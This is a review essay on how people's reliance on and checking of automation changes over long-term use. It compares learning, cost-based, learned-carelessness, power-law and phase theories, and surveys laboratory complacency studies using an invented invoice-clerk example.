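# Session length and long-term exposure in studies of reliance on automation

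## The gap between an hour in the laboratory and months of use

Studies of reliance on automation examine how far people use, follow and check machines that do part of their work, from autopilots and car navigation to software that reads X-rays and chatbots that draft letters. The research began in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with technical systems, and researchers in human-computer interaction now do it too. It has practical value because people sometimes leave a machine alone when they should step in, and sometimes reject a machine that would have served them well. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case of each. After a navigation system malfunctioned, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators refused to use automated controllers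 and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Sailors and mill operators use the same equipment for months or years, while participants in most experiments use the automation for the first time that day and never again. How much these experiments can reveal about long-term users depends on whether reliance keeps changing after the first hour, and researchers know far less about that than about the first hour.

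### Forty decisions, and a year of them

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment with a typical timetable. Participants gave their consent and filled in two questionnaires, one about themselves and one about their general readiness to trust. The experimenters then walked them through the screens. In a practice round, participants viewed 12 images, did a short memory task and made four choices, each between two alternatives. In the main experiment, they viewed 150 new images, repeated the memory task and made 40 choices with the help of an automated aid whose reliability the experimenters had set. They knew that the aid was imperfect, but not how reliable it was. Finally, they filled in two questionnaires about trust. The whole session took about half an hour, and the 40 choices took the people who came in person just under nine minutes on average.

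In an invented but ordinary case, a clerk in an accounts office uses software that reads scanned invoices and fills in the amount to pay. She approves 40 amounts a day, so after a year of 220 working days she has approved 8,800, or 220 times as many decisions as the experiment contained. In her first week she opens most of the scans. Nobody has told her to expect errors, and weeks go by without one. The phone keeps ringing, a colleague mentions that he no longer looks at the small amounts, and in spring the supplier updates the software. All of this happens before a wrong amount finally appears.

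*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated conversations with a chatbot, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day.

### What the terms mean

*Reliance* is the behavior of using automation, following its output or leaving it unchecked. The clerk relies on the software when she pays the amount it filled in. *Trust*, as Lee and See define it, is the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. The clerk would express trust by ticking "agree" beside "I can count on this software".

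Lee and See place trust on a path from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, and other factors can intervene along the way. An operator may trust an automated mode but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. So if the clerk's questionnaire scores rose over the year, that would not prove that she had stopped opening scans. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, found that protocols often do not define trust.

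*Verification* means looking at the information needed to judge whether the automation is right before accepting its output. The clerk does this by opening the scan. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation, as when the software turns 1,700 into 7,100 and the clerk approves it. Research on AI advice usually classifies this as over-reliance. An *omission error* is failing to act because the automation raised no alarm.

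*Complacency* means checking automation less often than a stated standard requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. If office rules require the clerk to check every scan above 1,000 and she opens one in five, she is complacent by that rule. A person who checks less after thousands of correct amounts may have learned that the software is good, and without a standard nobody can tell that apart from neglect. The literature uses the term more loosely. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes complacency as uncritical reliance that leads operators to think a system is more competent than it is.

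An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in both novices and experts when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This suggests that users do not grow out of complacency as they gain experience, but it does not show whether they become more complacent.

The *first failure* is the first automation failure a person meets. For the clerk, it is the first misread amount to reach her screen. Each person has only one first failure with a given system, so an experimenter studying how people behave before they have seen the automation fail gets one such observation from each participant. At every later failure, the participant already knows that the automation can fail.

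### Three clocks

"Long-term use" conflates three quantities that increase at different rates. *Time on task* is how long a person has been working without a break in the current session. *Exposure* is the experience a person has accumulated with one system, counted in events, sessions or months. *Calendar time* is the time since first use, including any periods when the person didn't use the system. A session is an uninterrupted period of use, the definition that *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives for chatbots.

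Time on task and exposure have different effects. Gouraud and colleagues summarise vigilance research as suggesting that people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, an effect usually called the vigilance decrement. They treat complacency separately, as a response to automation that rarely fails. This means that even a well-rested clerk can be complacent at the start of the week.

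Kjærup, Skov and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Studies in HCI Research*, repeat the point from research methodology that most things change over time, not because of it. Children, for example, become adults because of their genes and environment. But over months of use, people forget, colleagues pass on habits, and suppliers change the product. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the workshop proposal *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, list bugs, updates and shifting user needs among the things a system must withstand during a long study.

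Common changes to a study move the clocks as follows.

| Change to the study | Time on task | Exposure | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer session | rises | rises | hardly changes |
| More sessions of the same length | starts again each time | rises | rises |
| The same sessions, further apart | no change | no change | rises |
| More decisions per hour | no change | rises | no change |

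Participants in the same study can take different amounts of time to get the same exposure to automation. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, remote participants took 13 minutes 38 seconds to make 40 choices, while the in-person group took 8 minutes 54 seconds. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a trial of an AI decision aid for gig drivers, asked for seven days of use within a 14-day window because participants were not all available every day. One driver could therefore finish in a week and another in two.

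A longer session is a poor substitute for longer use because it increases time on task and exposure together. If an experimenter extends a session from half an hour to four hours and participants check the automation less, the cause could be tiredness or familiarity, and session length alone cannot separate the two. Four one-hour sessions on different days would give about the same exposure, but time on task would start from zero each day, and people would have nights in between to forget or reconsider.

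### How long the studies last

De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, states that most empirical work on AI-assisted decisions is limited to single sessions. Researchers measure accuracy, reliance and trust immediately after exposure, so they cannot tell whether an effect persists. This position paper does not count the studies, but it names some exceptions, including studies of repeated legal decisions, chess players using AI feedback, and logistics professionals working with a planning system.

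Several reviews have counted something close to duration. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPHERE*, examined 39 papers from January 2022 to September 2024 that introduced systems built on large language models. Only two of the papers studied the system in people's everyday lives, one for three days and the other for over six months. (The review classes both as "long-term", a category that starts at days.) Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on attempts to bring people's trust into line with what a system can actually do. They found 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. A laboratory study can bring people back for repeat sessions, so setting is only a rough guide to length, but laboratory studies don't follow people through a year of ordinary work.

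*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) covers 46 user studies, of which 63% measured trust more than once during the task and a third measured it only once. Repeated measurements within one task can track trust over minutes, but they do not make a study longitudinal in the sense used here, which requires measuring the same people again over days, months or years.

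None of these reviews tabulates how long participants worked, so the share of reliance experiments that end within an hour remains unknown. The nearest thing to a distribution covers a much wider field. Kjærup and colleagues collected 106 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, that appeared between 1982 and 2019 and reported longitudinal studies. The durations were:

| Duration | Papers |
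|---|---|
| 14 days or less | 16 |
| 2 to 4 weeks | 12 |
| 1 to 11 months | 31 |
| 1 year or more | 25 |
| Not specified | 22 |

The reviewers searched for the word "longitudinal", so their figures cannot show how rare longitudinal studies are. The papers they found also cover technology of every sort. Some of the longest studies analysed existing server records. Only a little over half of the papers discussed change or stability, so a long study does not necessarily produce a finding about change.

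Mitchell and colleagues list several longer controlled studies of chatbots, which ran from three to twelve weeks. These studies measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and psychological dependence, rather than whether people catch wrong advice.

Researchers keep studies short mostly for practical reasons. Ma and colleagues mention time, money and dropout, which could leave a long study with an unrepresentative sample if it is systematic. Experimenters often recognise the limits of short studies. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), a driving-simulator study, acknowledges that its participants had no experience with advanced safety features and that measuring changes in trust and behaviour would require a longitudinal study.

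These experiments also differ from daily use in their participants and procedure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers, and 20 had participants decide alone, then see the advice, then revise their decision if they wished. This procedure shows what each person would have done without help, but it also makes everyone do work that a long-term user may have given up, such as reading an invoice before seeing the software's reading of it.

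### How often automation fails

Experimenters need failures to observe, so they plant them. If the aid in the 40-choice experiment had been wrong one time in ten, participants would have met four errors in nine minutes, or about 27 an hour. By contrast, Gouraud and colleagues describe systems that fail once every 10 million hours of use, and whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of error. Someone who worked with such a system for 2,000 hours a year would wait 5,000 years, on average, for a failure. A single session at that rate would almost certainly contain none.

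Gouraud and colleagues credit the 10-million-hour figure to earlier work by Amalberti and by Parasuraman and Wickens, without naming a system or giving a count of failures and hours. The figure can therefore serve as a rough mark for the most reliable systems in operation, but not as a measured rate for autopilots or any other device.

People sometimes ought to step in even when the equipment has not failed. The same review describes the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, where the pilots had selected the wrong units for the descent. The automation followed that setting, and the aircraft descended far more steeply than they intended. A check was as necessary as it would have been after a breakdown, but a hardware failure rate would not include this case.

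Much everyday automation is also far less dependable. The logistics professionals whom de Jong mentions knew that their planning system was imperfect and still came to trust it over time. Long exposure to such a tool includes many failures, whereas the operator of a very reliable system may have a whole career of *error-free exposure*, or experience without a single failure, so findings about one kind of user may not apply to the other.

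Researchers need evidence, from studies of any length, on whether reliance keeps changing after the first hour and, if so, in which direction. If the clerk's habits settle on her first morning, a short experiment may come close to describing her year, at least as far as length is concerned. Participants in *Tailored to you* found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the sessions went on, in every experimental condition. This hints at growing reliance, although such ratings don't measure how often people skip checks. Long and colleagues warn that early excitement can inflate people's first impressions of a tool, in which case use might fall later. The clerk could also change what she checks without checking any less overall, by opening every scan from the one supplier whose invoices are messy and approving the rest unopened.

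## Theories of how reliance changes during error-free use

Suppose the clerk's software makes no mistakes for six months. At 40 invoices a day over 110 working days, she has approved 4,400 correct amounts. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how such a run affects people, and five are specific enough to compare. Most imply that she will open scans less often than on the first morning, but they differ on when the decline happens and whether it ends. All five concern exposure rather than time on task, so none involves the vigilance decrement.

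### Learning how often the software fails

The simplest account treats the clerk as someone who estimates a probability from experience. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula of this kind as a benchmark for people who work with an AI aid:

expected accuracy = (S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the accuracy a person expects beforehand, S is the weight of that expectation, expressed as an equivalent number of earlier observations, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs the person has seen since. Someone with no idea what to expect might regard every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is called a uniform prior, and it corresponds to p₀ = ½ and S = 2. After n correct outputs and no wrong ones, the expected accuracy is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the expected failure probability is 1/(n + 2).

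| Correct amounts seen | When the clerk gets there | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | before she starts | 50% |
| 20 | halfway through the first day | 4.5% |
| 200 | end of the first week | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | end of the fifth week | 0.1% |
| 4,400 | end of the sixth month | 0.02% |

The estimate shrinks by a factor of 11 over the first 20 events, which a short experiment can easily include, and by a further factor of 200 over the rest of the six months. Most of the proportional fall therefore comes after the first 20 events, even though they account for nearly all of the fall in percentage points.

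A learner of this kind can change a lot in the first hour or hardly at all, depending on her starting belief and how firmly she holds it. Suppose a colleague has told the clerk that about 5% of the amounts are wrong, and she believes it as firmly as if she had checked 100 invoices herself. After n correct amounts, her estimate is 5/(100 + n). After 20, it has fallen only from 5% to 4.2%, and an experimenter who watched her for that long might conclude that experience doesn't affect her. After 4,400, it is 0.11%.

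The formula also assumes that the clerk finds out each time whether the software was right. Experimenters can arrange that, but in an office, a clerk who approves an amount without opening the scan learns nothing about its accuracy unless the supplier complains later. If she opens one scan in five, she gathers evidence a fifth as fast. If she also counts every invoice that draws no complaint as correct, she becomes more confident than her evidence justifies. The formula also treats the failure rate as fixed, but a software update may change it.

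Biswas and colleagues examined whether people learn this way by reanalysing an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials in each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials the rating didn't change. Overall, ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494), but in trials where the rating moved, the slope was 0.949. People might therefore leave an estimate alone for a while and then correct it by roughly the right amount. The researchers are more cautious, because the higher figure excludes trials in which the rating stayed the same, and an unchanged rating can hide a small change of mind or result from rounding.

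During error-free use, rounding can hide changes in a learner's estimate of reliability. Once a learner with a uniform prior has seen eight correct outputs, each further one raises her estimate by less than one point on a 100-point scale. A later fall in her estimated failure rate from 1% to 0.02% would raise her rating only from 99 to 100. A questionnaire could therefore show little or no change over months in which that estimate fell fiftyfold.

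### When checking stops paying

Believing that failures are rare is not yet a reason to stop looking for them. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, argued that reduced monitoring is complacent only by comparison with an optimal rate. An operator with other work to do ought to look at a reliable machine less often than at an unreliable one. The simplest version of such a standard is to check whenever

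failure probability × loss from a missed failure > cost of a check

Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening a scan takes the clerk 5 seconds and sorting out a wrong payment takes 600. Checking then saves time on average as long as more than one amount in 120 is wrong. With a uniform prior, her estimate of the chance that an amount is wrong starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/22 after 20 correct amounts. At that point a check takes 5 seconds and saves an expected 27. Her estimate falls below 1/120 after 119 correct amounts, near the end of her third day. A session of 20 events would end long before then, so an experimenter would see her check every amount while checking was still worthwhile.

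More generally, this learner stops checking once n + 2 exceeds the loss from an error divided by the time a check takes. If a wrong payment took 6,000 seconds to put right, she would go on checking for 1,199 amounts, or 30 working days. In the sixth month she would still open a scan only where an error would take more than about six hours to put right. In a busier office, where the phone is ringing and a check effectively takes 10 seconds, she stops sooner, after 59 amounts. The clerk whose colleague warned her of a 5% error rate would carry on for 501 amounts, into her third week.

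If the clerk followed the rule exactly, she would open every scan until one particular afternoon and none after that. But invoices differ in value and clerks differ in what they expect, so even perfectly rational clerks would stop at different times for different suppliers. The average share of scans they opened would fall gradually, even though each stop was abrupt. A smooth curve for a whole office is therefore weak evidence of how any one clerk behaves.

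Checking a scan protects the clerk against an error in that scan, but it also lets her find out whether the software is still as good as it was. The rule leaves out this second benefit, which matters if the failure rate can change. A sensible clerk would keep opening a few scans after the 119th, especially after an update. How many depends on how often she thinks updates break the software, which the formula doesn't include.

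Researchers have built more elaborate standards for particular tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks at once, one of them automated, and assigns a penalty to the way they divide their attention. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a larger penalty than necessary. The best strategy in that model is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas the rule of one in 120 lets people check less as the automation builds a record of reliable performance, so the same operator can be complacent by one defensible standard but not by the other.

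### Learned carelessness

Under the cost rule, a clerk stops checking because she has weighed up whether it is worthwhile. The psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt proposed a cruder mechanism, which they called learned carelessness. Lüdtke, Osterloh and colleagues summarise it in *Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery in Flight Management Tasks* (2010). A person takes a precaution several times, and each time it proves unnecessary because no hazard appears. She then skips it because it takes time or effort, and the absence of harm strengthens the habit of skipping it.

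Lüdtke and colleagues turned the theory into a computer simulation of a pilot. The simulated pilot changes the aircraft's route on a display and sends the change to air traffic control. Controllers sometimes alter the altitude in their reply, so the procedure requires the pilot to check the vertical profile before pressing "Engage". One rule in the program directs the pilot's eyes to the display, and the next stores what the pilot sees there. The pilot almost always sees no change. The program then merges the two rules into one that skips the check and stores "no change" every time.

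The merged rule appears after the tenth repetition of the procedure, and the simulated pilot first uses it on the eleventh. Later in the simulation, a fuel pump fails and the aircraft has to stay at or below 10,000 feet. Air traffic control then sends a shortcut that includes an altitude of 11,000 feet. The simulated pilot engages the shortcut without checking the altitude, and the aircraft starts to climb. It notices the climb a while later, during routine monitoring. When it also has to watch a thunderstorm on the radar, it corrects the climb considerably later still. In another version, a system failure switches the simulated pilot to slower, deliberate processing until the problem is solved, and it catches the wrong altitude.

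After only ten repetitions, a learner with a uniform prior puts the chance of a failure at one in 12. With the clerk's numbers, a 5-second check would still save an average of 50 seconds. The main difference from the cost rule is that the merging step does not depend on how bad a missed change would be, whereas under the cost rule higher stakes keep people checking for longer.

However, the figure of ten comes from software, and Lüdtke and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, with a comparison against human pilots as the next step. In an earlier study with a similar purpose, *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, Lüdtke and Möbus (2005) analysed the autopilot of a Piper Cheyenne, a small twin-engined aircraft, at a Lufthansa training centre. They let a simulated pilot gradually drop steps from the correct procedure, then searched exhaustively for the errors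 that the shortened version could produce. This method helps designers find steps that people are likely to drop, but it can't be used to predict how soon a real pilot will drop them.

Some evidence from people suggests that precautions fade fast when nothing confirms the need for them. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on automation in cars, measured how much of a second task drivers did while driving. It found that drivers who knew the system's limits cut back on the second task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. But limits that drivers never encountered tended to drop out of their understanding of the system, and their awareness of the situation was lower by the second trial. A warning in the manual may therefore soon lose its effect if the system never does what the manual warns of.

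*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, puts learned carelessness inside a larger model with two feedback loops. A person's readiness to be complacent, which depends on the system, the situation and the person, shifts attention away from the automation. If the automation is working, paying less attention has no bad consequence, and this makes the person more ready to look away next time. This loop reinforces itself for as long as nothing goes wrong. The other loop starts when the automation fails and the person suffers for it, which lowers trust and brings attention back.

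The model predicts that someone who has never met a failure will check less in the sixth month than in the first week, because she has only ever been in the self-reinforcing loop. It does not predict how steeply her checking declines. Nothing in the loop sets a minimum level of checking, so whether she eventually stops altogether is also open. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), a simulation built from networks of simple connected units, shows that a fairly simple learning mechanism can reproduce the main laboratory findings: complacency itself, the effect of varying reliability, and the effect of occasionally returning control to the operator.

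In this account, the habit of skipping checks depends more on consequences than on failures. If the clerk approves a wrong amount and nobody ever notices, the skipped check had no bad result, and the habit grows. A person in the self-feeding loop never asks about such errors, though someone estimating the failure rate would need to hear about them to judge the software correctly.

### Steep at first, then flat

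Psychologists who study practice have long known that people improve quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Newell and Rosenbloom described this in 1981 as the power law of practice, which Mbelekani and Yang (2023), in *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*, apply to people who use or meet automated vehicles. The formula is

P = a + b·N⁻ᶜ

P is the predicted performance on trial N, a is the level P approaches with unlimited practice, b is the difference between first-trial performance and that level, and c is the rate of learning. On the first trial, N⁻ᶜ equals 1, so P is a + b. When b and c are positive, P falls as N grows, which suits measures such as errors or time taken.

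Nothing stops one from using the same curve for checking. Say that the clerk opens 90% of scans on her first day and would settle at 20% in the very long run, so that a is 20 and b is 70. These values are again invented. The share she opens on later days depends heavily on c:

| Working day | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 55% | 81% |
| 25 | 34% | 71% |
| 110 | 27% | 64% |
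| 220 | 25% | 61% |

With the faster rate, half of the total decline has happened by the fourth day, and only two points of it come in the second half-year. A study of a week or two would describe the year fairly well. With the slower rate, the clerk still opens nearly two-thirds of the scans after six months, 44 points above her final level. The same law describes both clerks. A researcher who sees only the first few days has to guess the final level from the bend in the curve, and with c = 0.1 the curve doesn't bend much.

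Most of the evidence that Mbelekani and Yang collect suggests that people learn to use automation quickly. Forster and colleagues had people use an automated driving system in five blocks and recorded reaction times, errors and an experimenter's ratings. Behaviour settled after the second block. In a follow-up with questionnaires, most drivers had a stable understanding of the system by the fifth use. Studies of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead, produced similar learning curves.

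These studies measured how well people operate and understand a system. Checking may not follow the same course. A driver can know what each button does by the fifth use and still look at the road a little less each month over the following year. Mbelekani and Yang widen "learning" to include trusting and accepting a system, which makes the power law apply to reliance by definition. They also point out that people can easily learn to misuse a system. A plateau may therefore mean that someone has settled into a bad habit.

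A good power-law fit also does not reveal the mechanism. The learner with a uniform prior has an expected failure probability of 1/(n + 2), which is exactly a power law with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 if one counts trials from two. People would produce curves of this shape whether they were acquiring a skill or only estimating a failure rate.

### Phases of adaptation in driving

Traffic researchers ask whether drivers offset part of a new device's safety benefit by changing how they drive. Martens and Jenssen (2012), in *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance*, define behavioural adaptation as unintended behaviour that follows a change to the road traffic system, such as driving closer to the car ahead because one's car has anti-lock brakes. They expect it when a driver thinks the device makes driving safer and sees an advantage in behaving differently. They say it normally reduces the safety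 benefit without eliminating it. How much a driver adapts depends partly on trust and can change over time.

One explanation is risk homeostasis, which Wilde proposed in 1982. The theory holds that drivers are content with a certain level of perceived risk. If a device makes the road feel safer than that, they speed up or look away until it feels as risky as before. Adaptation should stop once perceived risk is back at the level they are content with, and start again when something changes how risky the drive feels.

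Martens and Jenssen divide the process into five phases, which Mbelekani and Yang list with these durations:

| Phase | Duration |
|---|---|
| First encounter | the first day, 1 to 6 hours |
| Learning | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Trust | 1 to 6 months |
| Adjustment | 6 to 12 months |
| Readjustment | 1 to 2 years |

The later entries make most sense as time since first use. If they are right, an experiment of an hour or two ends within the first encounter, and even a six-month trial stops just as drivers begin to adjust. Under this scheme, unlike the power law, behaviour changes again after a year or more.

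The durations seem more exact than the evidence supports. Mbelekani and Yang repeat them without data and say that how long a study needs to be is an open question. Drivers' own reports suggest that getting used to adaptive cruise control takes about two weeks, which is shorter than the learning phase in the table. It is also unclear why the phases should depend on calendar time. A taxi driver meets more traffic in a month than a weekend driver does in a year, and would probably get through the phases sooner unless the changes come from forgetting, seasons or talk with other drivers.

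In the 1990s, experiments with Moray on a simulated milk-pasteurisation plant led Muir to propose that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) repeated the pasteurisation experiment twice and extended it to partially automated driving. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout, so the original order did not reappear. The first replication had only 12 participants, all male students, and the results don't rule out the stages, but they are another reason to be cautious about claims that trust develops in a fixed order.

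### Plateau, drift or events

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for the months after the first few sessions. If behaviour follows a power law with a fast learning rate, it levels off early. If people learn carelessness, or learn slowly from a firmly held starting belief, their behaviour can keep drifting for as long as nothing goes wrong. The phase scheme predicts further changes at six months and again after a year. Alternatively, behaviour may stay mostly the same until something happens, such as a fault or a near miss, and the events in a year may matter more than its length.

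The evidence that events influence trust is fairly good. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. Trust rose over the first interactions, fell after the system handed back control or malfunctioned, and then recovered. Lee likewise found that error-free use after a fault restored trust. In Lee and Moray's time-series model, current trust depends on earlier trust, how well the plant is running, and whether a fault has just occurred.

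In the 40-choice experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, failures of the aid changed trust more than successes did. Pure estimation would produce the same asymmetry, although people often take it as a sign that trust is emotional. After 20 correct outputs, a failure shifts the uniform-prior learner's estimate 21 times as far as another success would. Another result is harder to explain by estimation alone. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants lost more trust if their own final answer was also wrong, even though the advice carried the same information about the aid in both cases. The extra loss depended on the outcome of the trial, as one would expect if people learn from consequences.

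But all of this evidence concerns trust over minutes or a few sessions, in people who had met failures. Researchers could separate the accounts by measuring how often the same people check the automation between about their fifth session and their sixth month, while they have still seen no failure. If the rate stays flat, fast learning is enough to explain it. A steady fall would suggest drift. If the rate is flat except for sudden changes, researchers would need to find out what happened on those dates, perhaps an update or a remark by a colleague.

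A steady fall would still leave several explanations standing. To choose between them, a researcher would have to vary something besides time. For the clerk, the accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Twice as many invoices a day | Errors cost ten times as much | First failure after 4,400 correct amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the failure rate | estimate falls in half the days | no effect on the estimate | estimate doubles, to 0.05% |
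| Rational checking | she stops in half the days | she stops about ten times later | no return to checking, if she thinks the rate is fixed |
| Learned carelessness | habit forms sooner | little effect until an error does harm | checking returns if the failure hurts, then fades |
| Power law | faster if N counts invoices, no change if it counts days | none stated | none stated |
| Phases | no change, if the calendar governs | none stated | none stated |

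The oddest expectation, in the last column, is that the estimator changes nothing after the failure. With 4,400 correct amounts and one wrong one, she puts the failure rate at about one in 2,200, so a check takes five seconds and saves her only about a quarter of a second on average. Most people would probably open every scan the next morning, either because they took the failure as a sign that the software had changed or because they were reacting to the trouble it caused them. How quickly they went back to their old habits would help to show which.

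## Single sessions, from half an hour to four hours

People can become less watchful of automation within half an hour, and a single early failure can keep them careful for the rest of a two-hour session. Both findings come from laboratory experiments, in which researchers decide how reliable the automation is and when it fails. Few employers would give researchers that control over software their clerks use.

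A long session makes people tired as well as more familiar with the automation, so some experiments vary what people experience with the automation and others follow them as time on task increases. One experiment kept people awake all night.

### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults and described, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, what they believed was the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is a fuller paper, with 40 people in two experiments.

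Participants did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored four gauges. In every ten minutes, 16 faults made a pointer drift away from the middle of its gauge. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the pointer returned within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key.

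All participants worked for four 30-minute sessions, two hours in all, so this was not strictly a single session. For some, the software's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) in every ten minutes. For the others, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed faults they found. From the second ten minutes onwards, people with unchanging automation found significantly fewer. The group with changing automation was finding more than 80% after 40 minutes, while the other group's rate stayed low. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that a substantial difference began at about 20 minutes. The groups had watched the gauges equally well without automation. They also did the joystick and fuel tasks equally well throughout,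 so the group that found more faults was not neglecting its other work to do it.

The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same form hardens that view. The view is less likely to harden if the automation keeps changing.

However, everyone in this experiment used software that made errors. Even the better software missed a fault every five minutes, or 20 in the first 100 minutes. Participants may not have realised how often it failed, because a fault that neither they nor the software caught disappeared after ten seconds. Someone who looked away would have seen fewer failures than there were, much as the clerk hears nothing about a wrong amount unless a supplier complains.

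In the last 20 minutes, the software caught no faults. People who were used to unchanging automation then found more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

Among participants whose automation stayed at one level of reliability, those whose software missed seven faults in ten minutes were no better at finding them than those whose software missed two. This also fits badly with the idea that people estimate a failure rate and check accordingly, since they would then watch the worse software more closely. But if the 24 participants were spread evenly over the four schedules, only six worked with each, too few to conclude that the level of reliability doesn't matter.

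The effect also depended on having other work to do. When watching the gauges was the only task, people in the 1993 study found faults very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. An experiment that gives people one decision at a time and no other work may therefore find no complacency, even if there would be a lot of it in a busy office.

Session length can also distort the apparent benefits of automation. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults did the same three tasks in four half-hour cycles, each with ten minutes by hand, ten minutes with one task automated and ten more minutes by hand. At first, people monitored the gauges more accurately when software did the joystick task, but this advantage faded as they got better at doing all three tasks by hand. Stopping after one cycle would have led a researcher to overestimate how much the automation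 helped.

### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the effect of runs without automation errors, using two run lengths. The participants were 88 engineering students, who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system.

The students spent about four hours on the first day learning to diagnose faults without help, and on the second day they had to pass a 45-minute test. On the third day they got an automated aid, which named the cause of each fault and carried out the repair once they agreed. The readings they needed to check a diagnosis were hidden until they clicked on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, and each click showed one reading for ten seconds. This let the researchers count how many of the necessary readings each student looked at for each fault. Meanwhile, the students had to record the carbon dioxide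 level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

The researchers told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check every diagnosis. Five faults occurred in each half-hour. Half of the students saw five correct diagnoses before the aid got one wrong, and the other half saw 20. In each group, some students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students expected the session to last two and a half hours, so nobody could guess when it would end.

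These are the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

An earlier failure made students significantly less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. This result is weaker than the percentages suggest, because one more error among the students with an earlier failure would have taken it past the usual 5% threshold. Their click records also support this finding, however. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students with an early failure looked at 97.4% of the evidence they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. In an earlier experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had also found that people who experienced failures in training checked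 an aid more thoroughly.

Quadrupling the number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. But with 22 people in each cell, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable effect, so it doesn't show that short experiments are good enough. For students with no earlier failure, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36 percentage points fewer errors after the longer run to about 11 points more.

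Twenty correct diagnoses are also very few. Going from 5 to 20 multiplies exposure by 4, but reaching the clerk's 4,400 correct amounts would multiply it by another 220. The students also had good reason to keep checking. They had recently passed a test in making the diagnoses themselves, they knew the aid could be wrong, and researchers were recording what they did.

The amount of evidence the students looked at did not fall significantly over the two hours, with or without an early failure. If complacency takes weeks to develop, it had not properly begun at either point the experiment compared. But the result counts against treating the simulated pilot's ten repetitions as a literal forecast for people, since these students were still looking at nearly all the evidence after 20 correct diagnoses.

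Trust followed a different course from checking. In students with no early failure, it rose over the first three half-hours and fell sharply when the aid finally made a mistake. In those with an early failure, it fell at once and then slowly recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. These students' checking stayed close to complete throughout. The feedback loop that starts with a failure therefore had a more lasting effect on what they did than on how much they said they trusted the aid, which the questionnaire alone would not have shown.

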